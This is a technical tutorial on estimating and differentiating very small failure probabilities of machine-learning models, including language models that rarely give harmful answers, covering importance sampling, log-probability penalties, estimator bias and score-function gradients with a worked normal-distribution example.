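# How to differentiate an estimate of a rare failure probability and train on it

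## Why a sampled failure probability gives no usable gradient

A machine-learning model that behaves well on nearly every input can still fail on a very small share of them. An image classifier might misread one road sign in ten million, or a chatbot might give dangerous instructions once in a million conversations. Estimating such small probabilities is called rare-event estimation. To make a model fail less often, gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, also needs the derivative of the failure probability with respect to the model's parameters. Counting the failures in a batch of sampled inputs gives an estimate of the probability, but the derivative of that count is zero.

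### The failure probability

Write θ for the parameters of the model and x for a random input from a stated distribution. The failure margin g(x; θ) is a number computed from the model's output, and the model fails on x when the margin is zero or more. The failure indicator, written 1{g(x; θ) ≥ 0}, equals 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is its mean:

P(θ) = Pr[g(x; θ) ≥ 0] = E[1{g(x; θ) ≥ 0}]

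Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a problem of this form. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a score, called a logit, and under argmax decoding it outputs the token with the highest logit. In their experiments, the model fails when it outputs one particular token, so a natural margin is that token's logit minus the highest logit among the others. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead score whole responses for length or repetitiveness and count a failure when the score reaches a threshold. They follow the convention in reliability engineering, where failure means g ≤ 0, so formulas copied from that literature may need a sign change.

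P depends on both the model and the distribution. Eshra and colleagues build their prompt distributions from the token embeddings of a second language model, and their estimates vary substantially between these distributions. They use the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will meet the failure. The output can also be the random quantity. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix a single prompt and estimate how likely the model is to produce a response that an automated judge labels harmful.

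### A running example with a known answer

Let x be normal with mean μ and variance 1, and let failure occur when x ≥ b, so the margin is x − b. Set μ = 0 and b = 4. Every quantity of interest can then be written exactly using the standard normal density φ and its cumulative distribution function Φ.

| Quantity | Formula | Value at μ = 0, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 − Φ(b − μ) | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| dP/dμ | φ(b − μ) | 1.34 × 10⁻⁴ |
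| dP/db | −φ(b − μ) | −1.34 × 10⁻⁴ |
| d log P/dμ | φ(b − μ) / P | +4.23 |
| d log P/db | −φ(b − μ) / P | −4.23 |

P depends only on the gap b − μ, so raising the mean μ has the same effect as lowering the threshold b by the same amount. The derivatives of P with respect to μ and b therefore differ only in sign.

The last two rows hold the log-gradient, the gradient of log P:

∇ log P(θ) = ∇P(θ) / P(θ)

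It measures relative change. Raising b by 0.1 should multiply P by about exp(−0.423) = 0.655, and the exact factor is 0.652.

### Reasons to minimise a small probability

The simplest reason is scale. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. It would give one harmful response a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. Their measurements show how easily a developer could miss such failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with argmax decoding. When they drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, which samples each token with the probability the model assigns it, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some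 of that gap may come from the change of decoding, but the share rose steadily with the number of samples. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that behaviour nobody observed in development will become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much.

Ordinary training does little to reduce the probability of a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, points out that training for good average performance can leave the probability of catastrophic events uncontrolled, and that even billions of samples may not contain one. Because a system typically spends more time in deployment than in training, its failure rate could be low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to cause a failure eventually.

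Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives distribution shift as the main reason to reduce P, the failure probability under the test distribution. Inputs that were rare in testing can become common when circumstances change or when an attacker looks for them. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure probability in deployment is at most c × P, so cutting P a thousandfold offsets a thousandfold shift. No such limit applies to an attacker who repeatedly submits the one bad input. A listener at the talk raised roughly this objection, asking why the probability on an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, faces the same difficulty. He also suggested randomising the details that testers cannot fake convincingly,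 so that the real trigger has at least some probability under the test distribution. This only partly answers the objection, because the Alignment Research Center concedes that testers cannot tell whether a system will fail on a particular trigger that they neither know of nor can construct.

When the distribution covers the failures, Wu and Hilton propose training the model to lower the estimate of P, for instance by gradient descent "if the estimate were a differentiable function of the model's parameters". A plain sampled estimate is not differentiable, and it is also far too noisy.

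### Failures are too rare to appear in a batch

Suppose P = 10⁻⁶ and each training step uses a batch of 1,000 inputs. A batch then contains 0.001 failures on average, so about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain none and give an estimate of exactly zero. The other gives 10⁻³, which is a thousand times too large. The estimates are right on average, but no single training step gets a value close to P. Wu and Hilton note that once the probability falls well below one over the number of samples, the sample mean is almost always zero and can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. They work with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as do Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

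The squared relative error puts a number on this. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of its true value, given per sample. With N independent samples, the typical relative error is the square root of (squared relative error / N). The failure indicator has variance P(1 − P), so for plain sampling

squared relative error = (1 − P) / P ≈ 1 / P

In the running example this comes to about 31,600 draws, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 3.2 million. At P = 10⁻⁶, the same accuracy takes 100 million draws.

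Estimating the gradient takes about as many draws as estimating the probability. The derivative of the normal density with respect to μ is the density times (x − μ), so at μ = 0 the derivative dP/dμ is the mean of x × 1{x ≥ 4}. The squared relative error of that product is about 31,700 for a single draw, so 10% error again requires 3.2 million draws. The two figures nearly agree because almost all failures lie just above 4, so x hardly varies among them, and most of the noise comes from whether a draw is a failure at all. These draws give only one gradient, at one setting of the parameters. The number needed grows as training succeeds, since every tenfold reduction in P requires ten times as many draws at the next step.

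### The indicator is flat where it can be differentiated

More computing power would help with rarity up to a point, but not with the second obstacle, which is easiest to see with b. For a fixed set of N draws, the estimate of P is the fraction of draws at or above b. Its graph as a function of b is a staircase that falls by 1/N whenever b rises past a draw and is level everywhere else. Its slope is therefore zero except at the draws, where it is undefined, while the true derivative is −1.34 × 10⁻⁴. More draws make the steps smaller and more numerous, but the slope between them is still zero. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, describes the difficulty in finance, where some options pay a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level. A Monte Carlo average of a discontinuous function is a finite sum of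 discontinuous functions, so it is not differentiable.

The same thing happens in a neural network. Automatic differentiation software computes gradients by applying the chain rule through a program. It can compute the derivative of the margin g with respect to θ, but it then multiplies that derivative by the slope of the indicator, which is zero on both sides of the jump. Some libraries raise an error at the comparison instead of returning zero. Either way, a sampled failure contributes nothing to the gradient, even if it took a million draws to find.

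Replacing the derivative of a mean with the mean of the derivatives is invalid when the position of a jump depends on the parameter. *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) gives an example in which ε is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the value is t if ε is below t and 0 otherwise. The mean value is t², with derivative 2t. The derivatives of the individual values average only t, half the true gradient, because they leave out the draws whose value changes from 0 to t as t grows. A failure indicator is constant apart from its jump, so its derivatives average to zero and the whole gradient is missing.

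One could instead shift the parameter slightly and recount the failures. With the same draws at b = 4 and b = 4.01, the two counts differ by the number of draws that fall between those values. Each draw does so with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so estimating the difference with a 10% error takes about 76 million draws, over twenty times as many as estimating P with the same error. Fries notes that a larger shift reduces the sampling error but biases the derivative.

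### Two ways in which parameters enter

The available remedy depends on where θ appears in the expression for P. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) writes a general average as ∫ p(x; θ) f(x; φ) dx. It calls θ, the parameters of the probability density, distributional parameters, and φ, the parameters of the function being averaged, structural parameters.

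In some models, the parameters θ determine the sampling probabilities. Examples are a language model at positive temperature and a stochastic policy, which is a controller that chooses its actions at random. Training changes how often each output occurs, while the rule for what counts as a failure stays fixed. In the running example, μ is such a parameter.

In other models, such as a deterministic classifier or a language model under argmax decoding, the parameters move the failure boundary, the set of inputs where the margin is exactly zero. The input distribution stays fixed, and training changes which inputs fall on the failing side. In the example, b is such a parameter. Mohamed and colleagues leave such structural parameters out of their survey. The omission matters little when the function f is smooth, because averaging the gradients of f usually gives the right answer. When f is a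 failure indicator, structural parameters are the harder case.

Automatic differentiation also gives wrong gradients for distributional parameters, but for a different reason. A program that samples text treats the sampled tokens as constants, so the gradient omits the effect of θ on which tokens are drawn. *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2022), which presents a system for differentiating programs that make random choices, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The loss is 0 for heads and −θ/2 for tails, so the expected loss is (θ² − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.5. Ordinary automatic differentiation accounts for the loss on tails falling as θ grows, but not for tails becoming less likely. Its average gradient is −(1 − θ)/2, which is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so gradient descent keeps increasing θ past the optimum.

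If θ parameterizes the model's output distribution, the missing gradient term can be recovered, because the model gives the probability of each output and that probability is a smooth function of θ. This doesn't work for a fixed input distribution, which doesn't depend on θ. Fries shows that the missing term then comes entirely from cases where the margin is exactly zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution almost never produces one.

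The division depends partly on how we write the randomness. If x = μ + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, failure means ε ≥ b − μ, so μ now moves the boundary. Hilton similarly notes that a random model is equivalent to a deterministic one that receives random bits alongside its input. Turning b into a distributional parameter is harder, because it requires the probability density of the margin itself. We know that density in the example, where x − b is normal with mean −b, but nobody can write it down for the margin of a neural network. So when a model supplies the probabilities of its outputs, it is usually worth keeping the problem in terms of those probabilities.

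### Importance sampling

The standard answer to rarity is importance sampling: draw from a distribution in which failures are common, and correct for having done so. Let p be the original distribution and q the new one, the proposal. Then

P = E_p[1{failure}] = E_q[w(x) × 1{failure}], with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p has a weight of one thousandth. Averaging the weighted indicator over draws from q gives an unbiased estimate of P, provided that q gives positive probability to every failure that p can produce. Angell and colleagues require q to give positive probability to every output that p can produce. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) requires this only for failures, which is enough because other outputs contribute zero to the average.

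The best proposal for estimating P is p restricted to the failures and rescaled to sum to one. Every weight then equals P, so a single draw gives P exactly, but computing those weights already requires P. Cruder proposals also help. In the running example, if the proposal is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, half of the draws fail, the weight is exp(8 − 4x), and the squared relative error falls from about 31,600 to 4.5. About 450 draws then give P to within 10%, compared with 3.2 million before. The gains are smaller on real models. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of a language model by altering its internal activations, use it as the proposal, and match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Parulekar and Liu report that when importance sampling searches over input text, it often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so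 the estimate is again zero.

A good proposal by itself restores the derivative with respect to μ but not the one with respect to b. Even when half of the draws fail, the derivative of the weighted average with respect to b is zero, because b appears only inside the indicator. The weight, however, contains p(x; μ), which varies smoothly with μ. Differentiating the weight with the draws and the proposal held fixed gives x × w(x) for each failure and zero for every other draw. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of dP/dμ.

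## Minimising the probability or its logarithm

Importance sampling can give an unbiased estimate of ∇P for parameters like μ. When training on this estimate, developers also want the model to do its ordinary job, so they add the failure term to a task loss L(θ) that measures how well the model does that job. The form of the failure term determines how strongly it counteracts L and when it stops doing so.

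### Three penalties

The simplest objective is L + λP, with a fixed weight λ. If λ is the added loss from one failure, in the same units as the task loss L, this objective is the expected total loss per input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes such a loss function, in which a dangerous event is very rare but has a very high loss.

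The difficulty is that ∇P = P × ∇ log P, so the gradient shrinks along with P. In the running example, where P depends only on the gap b − μ:

| Gap b − μ | P | Slope of P in μ | Slope of log P in μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 4.43 × 10⁻³ | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.23 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.19 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.16 |

Suppose the task loss rises by 0.01 for each unit of gap. Starting from a gap of 4, a weight λ of 100 on P widens the gap only to 4.07, where the two slopes balance and P is still 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing P to 10⁻⁶ takes a weight of about 2,000, which would make the failure term almost 900 times as steep as the task loss at a gap of 3. If λ is the actual loss from a failure, stopping at the balance point is correct. If the developer picked λ by trial and error early in training, the penalty's slope will probably become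 too small before P is low enough.

With L + λ log P, the penalty has a similar slope at every level of risk. A weight of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.042 at a gap of 4, four times that of the task loss, and the slope grows as the gap widens. Training would therefore keep sacrificing task performance to reduce P from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, which hardly changes the expected number of failures. The logarithm has no lower limit, so only a steeper task loss or a decision to stop training would end this trade.

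A third option is λ max(0, log(P/P\*)), where P\* is a target. Its gradient is λ times the gradient of log P while P exceeds P\*, and zero below that. With a target of 10⁻⁶, the example stops at a gap of 4.75. This penalty needs a good estimate of P as well as its gradient, because an estimate that falls below the target by chance switches the penalty off. Under plain sampling, that would happen in almost every batch.

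∇P and ∇ log P point in the same direction, so the choice between them affects only the step size and the balance with the task loss. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tested that balance in practice in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They note that standard reinforcement learning, which samples outputs from the model and adjusts their probabilities according to a reward, directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples one. Their method, RePULSe, adds a second loss that lowers the log-probability of bad outputs drawn from a separately trained proposal. In a small test, they trained DistilGPT2 on one prompt with two-token answers so they could calculate exactly the total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all, while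 RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level at nearly the same average reward. RePULSe changes the source of the samples as well as the objective, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm.

Some familiar losses behave like P even though they contain a logarithm. Unlikelihood training penalises −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token of probability p, and its gradient is p/(1 − p) times the gradient of log p, a factor of about 0.001 when p = 0.001. Zhao and colleagues expect this loss to work well early in training and poorly on outputs that are already rare, though they did not test this.

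### Several failure modes

Suppose a model can fail in several ways that don't overlap, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, which add up to P. Each objective then gives the modes different weights:

| Penalty | Weight on ∇ log Pᵢ |
|---|---|
| λP | λPᵢ |
| λ log P | λPᵢ / P |
| λ × the sum of log Pᵢ | λ |
| λ × the sum of max(0, log(Pᵢ/P\*ᵢ)) | λ while Pᵢ exceeds its target P\*ᵢ, then 0 |

If two failure modes have probabilities 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸, either of the first two penalties gives the rarer mode a hundred-thousandth of the weight of the more common one. Taking the logarithm of the total doesn't help the rarer mode, at least until training has reduced the probability of the more common one to a similar level. This weighting is reasonable if all failures are equally harmful and the input distribution is right, but it is a poor choice if the rarer mode is much more harmful or if a change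 in the inputs could make it common.

Adding the logarithms gives both modes equal weight, although halving the probability of the more common one prevents 100,000 times as many failures as halving the other. Setting a separate target for each mode avoids putting effort into modes that are already rare enough. Both approaches require the developer to list the modes in advance and estimate each probability separately.

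RePULSe averages its loss over prompts, so with a hard threshold for bad outputs it would minimise the average of log P across prompts. A prompt with a 10⁻⁸ chance of a bad answer then counts as much as one with a 10⁻³ chance. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead weighted outputs by exp(−β × reward), where β is a positive constant, so the average of this weight replaces P. In limited testing, they found that a hard threshold did worse, and suspected this was partly because it can give no learning signal when no sample crosses it.

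### The logarithm of an estimate

Let P̂ be an unbiased estimate of P from N draws. The logarithm curves downwards, so an overestimate raises log P̂ by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log P̂ is therefore below log P. Writing s for the squared relative error of one draw and expanding the logarithm around P gives

E[log P̂] ≈ log P − s / (2N)

Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, derive the general form of this error, which is the function's curvature times the variance of one draw, divided by 2N. Their theorem assumes that the function's slope is bounded. The logarithm's slope is unbounded near zero, so the formula holds only when P̂ rarely comes close to zero. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the same kind of expansion to a power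 of an estimated integral and compares the prediction with simulations of a case with a known answer.

In the running example with proposal N(4, 1), s is 4.5, so the log-probability estimated from 100 draws is too low by about 0.023 on average. The formula applies to plain sampling only with far more than 31,600 draws.

Luo, Beatson and colleagues (2020) point out in *SUMO* that such estimates are lower bounds on average, and that an optimiser can always find parameters that make the bias arbitrarily large. A lower bound is safe to maximise, because raising it also raises the true value or tightens the bound. Minimising it is risky because, as the formula shows, training can lower the average of log P̂ by increasing s, which only makes the estimate noisier, instead of by reducing P.

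A batch without failures causes a worse problem, because P̂ is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) notes that log P̂ therefore has infinite bias for any fixed number of samples. No formula based on a fixed number of plain draws can remove the bias completely, because its average tends to a finite limit as P approaches zero, whereas log P tends to minus infinity.

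Skipping batches with no failures undoes the benefit of the logarithm. Under plain sampling, the estimate of d log P/dμ at μ = 0 is the average of x over the failing draws. This is correct on average over the batches that contain a failure, but if NP is small, only a fraction of about NP of the batches do. The average step is then NP × ∇ log P = N∇P, which vanishes as P falls, just as it does when minimising P directly. The log objective therefore needs a proposal that keeps failures common as P falls. With the proposal N(4, 1), a batch of 10 draws has no failures about once in 1,000 times.

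### The bias of the ratio

The log-gradient is ∇P / P, and in practice both parts are estimates. Let D be one component of ∇P, and write the two estimates as D̂ = D(1 + c) and P̂ = P(1 + a), where the relative errors a and c average zero. Expanding 1/(1 + a) as 1 − a + a² and averaging gives

E[D̂ / P̂] ≈ (D / P) × (1 + E[a²] − E[ac])

Both correction terms are proportional to 1/N. The first is s/N and comes from dividing by a noisy number. The second is the covariance of the two relative errors, which is zero if the numerator and denominator use separate draws.

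For μ in the running example, each failing draw from N(4, 1) adds its importance weight w(x) to the denominator and x × w(x) to the numerator. The relevant averages have exact expressions:

- E[a²] = 4.51/N
- E[ac] = 4.38/N with shared draws, and 0 with separate ones

The relative bias is therefore about 0.14/N with shared draws and 4.5/N with separate ones, or 0.14% and 4.5% at N = 100. Because x hardly varies among the weighted failures, the numerator with shared draws is close to 4.2 times the denominator in every batch. Their relative errors are therefore nearly equal and mostly cancel in the ratio. The cancellation would be weaker if different failures contributed gradients in different directions.

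When the numerator and denominator are computed from the same draws, the ratio is a self-normalised estimate, a weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights. Zhao and colleagues use such an estimate for the second loss in RePULSe.

### A floor on the estimate

The simplest way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant ε to P̂. The objective becomes log(P + ε), whose gradient is the gradient of log P multiplied by P/(P + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁶, the gradient is half that of log P at P = 10⁻⁶ and about 1% of it at P = 10⁻⁸. The objective therefore behaves like log P when P is well above ε and like P/ε when P is well below it. This makes ε a soft target, which may be useful to a developer who would be satisfied with a risk of ε.

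However, the floor hides differences between probabilities below it. For plain sampling, van Opheusden and colleagues use log((m + 1)/(M + 1)), where m is the number of failures in M draws. With M = 1,000, the estimated probability can never be below about 10⁻³. If the true value is 10⁻⁶, the log estimate is too high by almost 7, so the floor replaces an infinite downward bias with a large upward one.

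Wu and Hilton faced the same problem when scoring their estimation methods, many of which often returned zero. They transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b, where b keeps the result above zero, and fitted a, b and c using tokens whose true probabilities they had measured by brute force. Developers usually have no such measurements during training, so they must choose ε based on the level of risk that matters.

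### A running average of the denominator

Another option is to carry the denominator over from one step to the next. Wang, Fang and Liu (2014), in *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent*, study objectives that apply a nonlinear function to an average, and list the estimation of rare probabilities among the applications. They trace the basic scheme to earlier work by Yuri Ermoliev. For log P, each step does two things:

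1. Update the running average: y ← (1 − β)y + βP̂.
2. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − α × ∇P̂ / y.

Here ∇P̂ is the estimate of ∇P from the current batch, and α and β are step sizes. An empty batch is harmless because the numerator is zero and y only shrinks slightly. But the parameters must change slowly compared with the average y, so that y stays close to the current P. *Solving Stochastic Compositional Optimization is Nearly as Easy as Solving Stochastic Optimization* (2020) bounds the bias of the gradient by a multiple of the gap between y and P.

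Successful training makes P harder to track because P keeps falling. If β = 0.1 and P falls by 5% per step, y settles at 1.9 times the current P, and the estimated log-gradient is about half its correct size. If P falls by 10% or more per step, the ratio of y to P keeps growing. It is more dangerous for y to be too low, because if P suddenly rises a hundredfold, the next step is about nine times too large.

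Wang and colleagues prove that their method converges, but more slowly than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For nonsmooth convex problems, the error falls as k^(−1/4) after k samples, compared with k^(−1/2) for an ordinary average. The later paper's title describes the general problem more favourably.

A running average doesn't necessarily reduce the bias either. In the running example with fixed parameters and β = 0.1, the relative bias is about −0.20/N for batches of N draws, larger in magnitude than the 0.14/N from sharing draws within a batch. The main advantage of a running average is that it still works with empty batches.

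### Randomising the number of draws

Making the number of draws random can remove the bias. Van Opheusden and colleagues sample until the model first fails. If that takes K draws, they estimate log P as −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or zero when K = 1. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance never exceeds π²/6, however small P is. But it takes 1/P draws on average, or about 31,600 in the running example.

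The same procedure gives an unbiased log-gradient for μ, because d log P/dμ at μ = 0 is the average of x among failures and the first failing draw is a fair sample from them. Using a proposal requires fewer draws. One can sample from N(4, 1), discard the non-failures, and keep each failure with probability w(x)/w(4), which takes about 11 draws per accepted sample. This requires a tight upper limit on the weights, which is easy to find here but generally not for a neural network.

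Luo and colleagues remove the bias by truncating a series at random. In their generative models, the probability of a data point is an average over unobserved variables. The log of an importance-sampling estimate of this probability rises on average towards the true log probability as the number of draws grows, so they write the true log probability as the one-draw estimate plus a series of corrections, one for each extra draw. They stop after a random number of corrections and divide each correction by the probability of reaching it, which makes up for the times they stop sooner.

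The drawback is variance, which Luo and colleagues could not prove to be finite for their estimator. Any stopping rule that guaranteed finite variance would need infinite computation on average. They instead used a rule that computes about five terms on average, and found that gradient descent still converged, even when minimising a log-probability. Their method also needs every weight to be positive. In the running example, a failure indicator makes half of the weights zero, so the one-draw estimate would often be minus infinity.

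A series for 1/P avoids that problem. For any constant c greater than P/2,

1/P = (1/c) × [1 + (1 − P/c) + (1 − P/c)² + …]

The log-gradient can be estimated without bias by replacing each factor with 1 − P̂/c from a fresh batch, truncating the series at random, and multiplying by an independent estimate of ∇P. An empty batch contributes a factor of 1. *Addressing nonlinearities in Monte Carlo* (2016) develops this approach for general functions, using a Taylor series of random length, and finds that the choice of expansion point controls how fast the estimate converges and how many draws it uses. Here the expansion point is c. If c is ten times P, each term is only 10% smaller than the last, so the series needs many batches.

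In the running example, this effort would gain little. With 100 shared draws from N(4, 1), the bias of 0.14% is well below the sampling noise of about 0.9%.

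## Gradients when the parameters change the sampling probabilities

For a model that samples its outputs, such as a language model at positive temperature, the gradient of P or log P can be computed by differentiating the output probabilities instead of the failure indicator. Deterministic models need a different method.

### Deriving the gradient

Let F be the set of failing outputs, which stays fixed as θ changes, and let p(x; θ) be the probability density of output x. The derivation has four steps:

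1. Write the failure probability as an integral over the failing outputs: P(θ) = ∫_F p(x; θ) dx.
2. Move the derivative inside the integral: ∇P = ∫_F ∇p(x; θ) dx.
3. Replace ∇p with p × ∇ log p. The two are equal because ∇ log p = ∇p / p.
4. Rewrite the integral as an average over outputs sampled from the model: ∇P = E[1{failure} × S(x; θ)], where S = ∇ log p(x; θ).

S is the score function, and averaging the last expression over samples gives the score-function gradient. The indicator only multiplies the score, so we don't need to differentiate it. A person or program that answers only yes or no can therefore decide what counts as a failure.

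Step 2 is valid if p is differentiable in θ and a single integrable function of x bounds the size of ∇p for all parameter values near θ. The normal density meets both conditions, but a distribution whose range depends on θ does not. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and θ, with θ above 1, and a failure occurs when x exceeds 1. Then P = 1 − 1/θ, whose derivative is 1/θ². The score is −1/θ across the whole range, so the formula gives −P/θ, which has the wrong sign. The formula leaves out the new failures that appear at the top of the range as θ grows.

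A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so the integral is a finite sum, and step 2 holds whenever the probability of each text is differentiable. This condition holds when sampling from the model's full distribution over tokens. It does not hold for top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, because a text's probability jumps when a small change in θ adds one of its tokens to the kept set or removes one from it.

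Peter Glynn, Martin Reiman and Alan Weiss, and Reuven Rubinstein developed this estimate in the 1980s to measure how simulation results depend on the simulation's parameters. Their name for it, the likelihood-ratio method, reflects another derivation, which differentiates the importance weight p(x; θ)/p(x; θ₀) at θ = θ₀. In reinforcement learning, the estimate is the basis of REINFORCE, which Zhao and colleagues credit to Williams (1992).

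### The log-gradient is an average over failures

Dividing the result of step 4 by P gives

∇ log P = E[1{failure} × S] / P = E[S | failure]

The log-gradient is therefore the mean score among failures only. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to define how sensitive a rare event is to a parameter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for successes, in order to train language models to answer correctly more often.

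In the running example, the score for μ is x − μ. At μ = 0, the mean of x among draws above 4 is 4.23, which matches the exact log-gradient. The standard deviation of x among those draws is only 0.22, so a single failure typically gives the log-gradient to within about 5%, and nearly all of the computation goes into finding that failure.

### Failing texts from a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of its token probabilities. The score of a text y is therefore a sum:

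S(y; θ) = Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

This is the gradient that ordinary training on the text would use, so existing software computes it in one backward pass. Descending log P lowers the log-probability of failing texts, while ordinary training on them would raise it. Each failing text has weight p(y)/P, its share of all failures. Failures sampled from the model already occur in these proportions.

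A failing text also contains many harmless tokens, and the gradient lowers their log-probabilities too. On average this cancels out. Consider the failing texts that share the same opening h. Averaged over them, the derivative of log p with respect to the logit of the next token v is

p(v | h) × [Pr(failure | h, v) / Pr(failure | h) − 1]

Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.001 and otherwise refuses. Half of the compliant answers are failures, and none of the refusals are. If the choice is treated as a single token, the derivative is 0.999 for complying and −0.999 for refusing, so a descent step lowers the logit for complying and raises the logit for refusing. For a later comma that has no effect on whether the answer fails, the ratio in the brackets is 1 and the derivative is zero. But in any single failing text, the comma contributes a nonzero gradient,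 which is noise. Long texts contain many such tokens, so a single failure won't give the 5% accuracy for them that it gives in the running example.

### Baselines when almost every reward is zero

Reinforcement learning usually reduces this kind of noise with a baseline, a number c subtracted from the reward. Here the reward is the failure indicator, and the estimate becomes the average of (1{failure} − c) × S. The average score over all outputs is zero, because their total probability is always one. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a constant baseline therefore adds no bias.

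The best constant is E[1{failure} × ‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]. This follows from a general formula that *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterning, derives by minimising the total variance. In the running example, the best constant is 0.00057 and removes only 0.06% of the variance. Using the average reward, P, as the constant removes 0.006%. If b were 0, so that half of all draws failed, the best constant would remove 73%.

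The baseline does so little because it mainly changes the contribution of draws that don't fail, from zero to −c × S. When failures are rare, those contributions have almost no noise, and the noise comes from whether the batch contains a failure. The common leave-one-out baseline subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt, so a batch with no failures gives a gradient of exactly zero.

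The average score over the K of N draws that fail is a much better estimate of the log-gradient. The total score among failures rises and falls with K, so dividing by K removes most of the noise. In the running example, with enough draws to produce several failures, the squared relative error is about 82 per draw, compared with 31,700 for the plain estimate of ∇P. This helps only with the log-gradient, because converting it back to ∇P requires an estimate of P, which brings the noise back.

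Skipping batches with no failures still shrinks the average gradient. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems with verifiable answers, gives the exact factor as 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. With 1,000 plain draws in the running example, the average gradient is only 3.1% of the log-gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* interprets this shrinkage as a change of objective. It expands the logarithm as

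log P = −Σₖ (1 − P)ᵏ / k

and shows that the estimate from N samples is an unbiased gradient of the first N terms. One sample gives the gradient of P, and more samples bring the objective closer to log P. For correct answers, the approximation improves as training raises their probability. For failures, it gets worse as training succeeds.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also subtracts the average score of all N samples. This average has an expected value of zero, so it can serve as a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that an estimator subtracts to cancel noise. The paper doesn't prove that the subtraction reduces variance, but finds that it generally does in practice, especially with few samples. For rare failures, it cancels almost no noise, and with enough draws for several failures, it would raise the variance in the running example by about 0.06%. The practical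 version also skips the subtraction when no sample earns a reward, and *SERA* (2026) gives the resulting factor as 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ⁻¹. *SERA* therefore allocates more samples to prompts with lower success rates, but a fixed budget limits how much this can help at P = 10⁻⁶.

A baseline can also depend on the text so far. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) notes that such a baseline adds no bias as long as it uses only what came before the current token. A natural choice is the estimated probability that the text will end in failure. Suppose a model complies once in 10,000 answers, and a later choice between two equally likely tokens decides whether a compliant answer fails. A baseline of 0.5 at that later choice halves the variance of the gradient for its logit. The remaining variance comes from whether the model complied, and no baseline makes compliance more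 frequent. For the earlier choice of whether to comply, replacing the actual outcome with the failure probability predicted right after that choice also halves the gradient's variance, but it introduces bias if the prediction is wrong.

Larger savings require a proposal that makes failures common, and its choice determines how much noise the importance weights add.

### How large the log-gradient can be

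The log-gradient can be moderate even though computing it involves dividing by a tiny P. Its size matters for choosing a step size and spotting faulty estimates. For a single parameter, the variance of the score S is the Fisher information, I = E[S²], which equals 1 in the running example.

The simplest bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because the average score is zero, dP/dθ = E[(1{failure} − P) × S]. The inequality limits the size of this average to the product of the two standard deviations, √(P(1 − P)) × √I. Dividing by P gives

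|d log P/dθ| ≤ √((1 − P)/P) × √I

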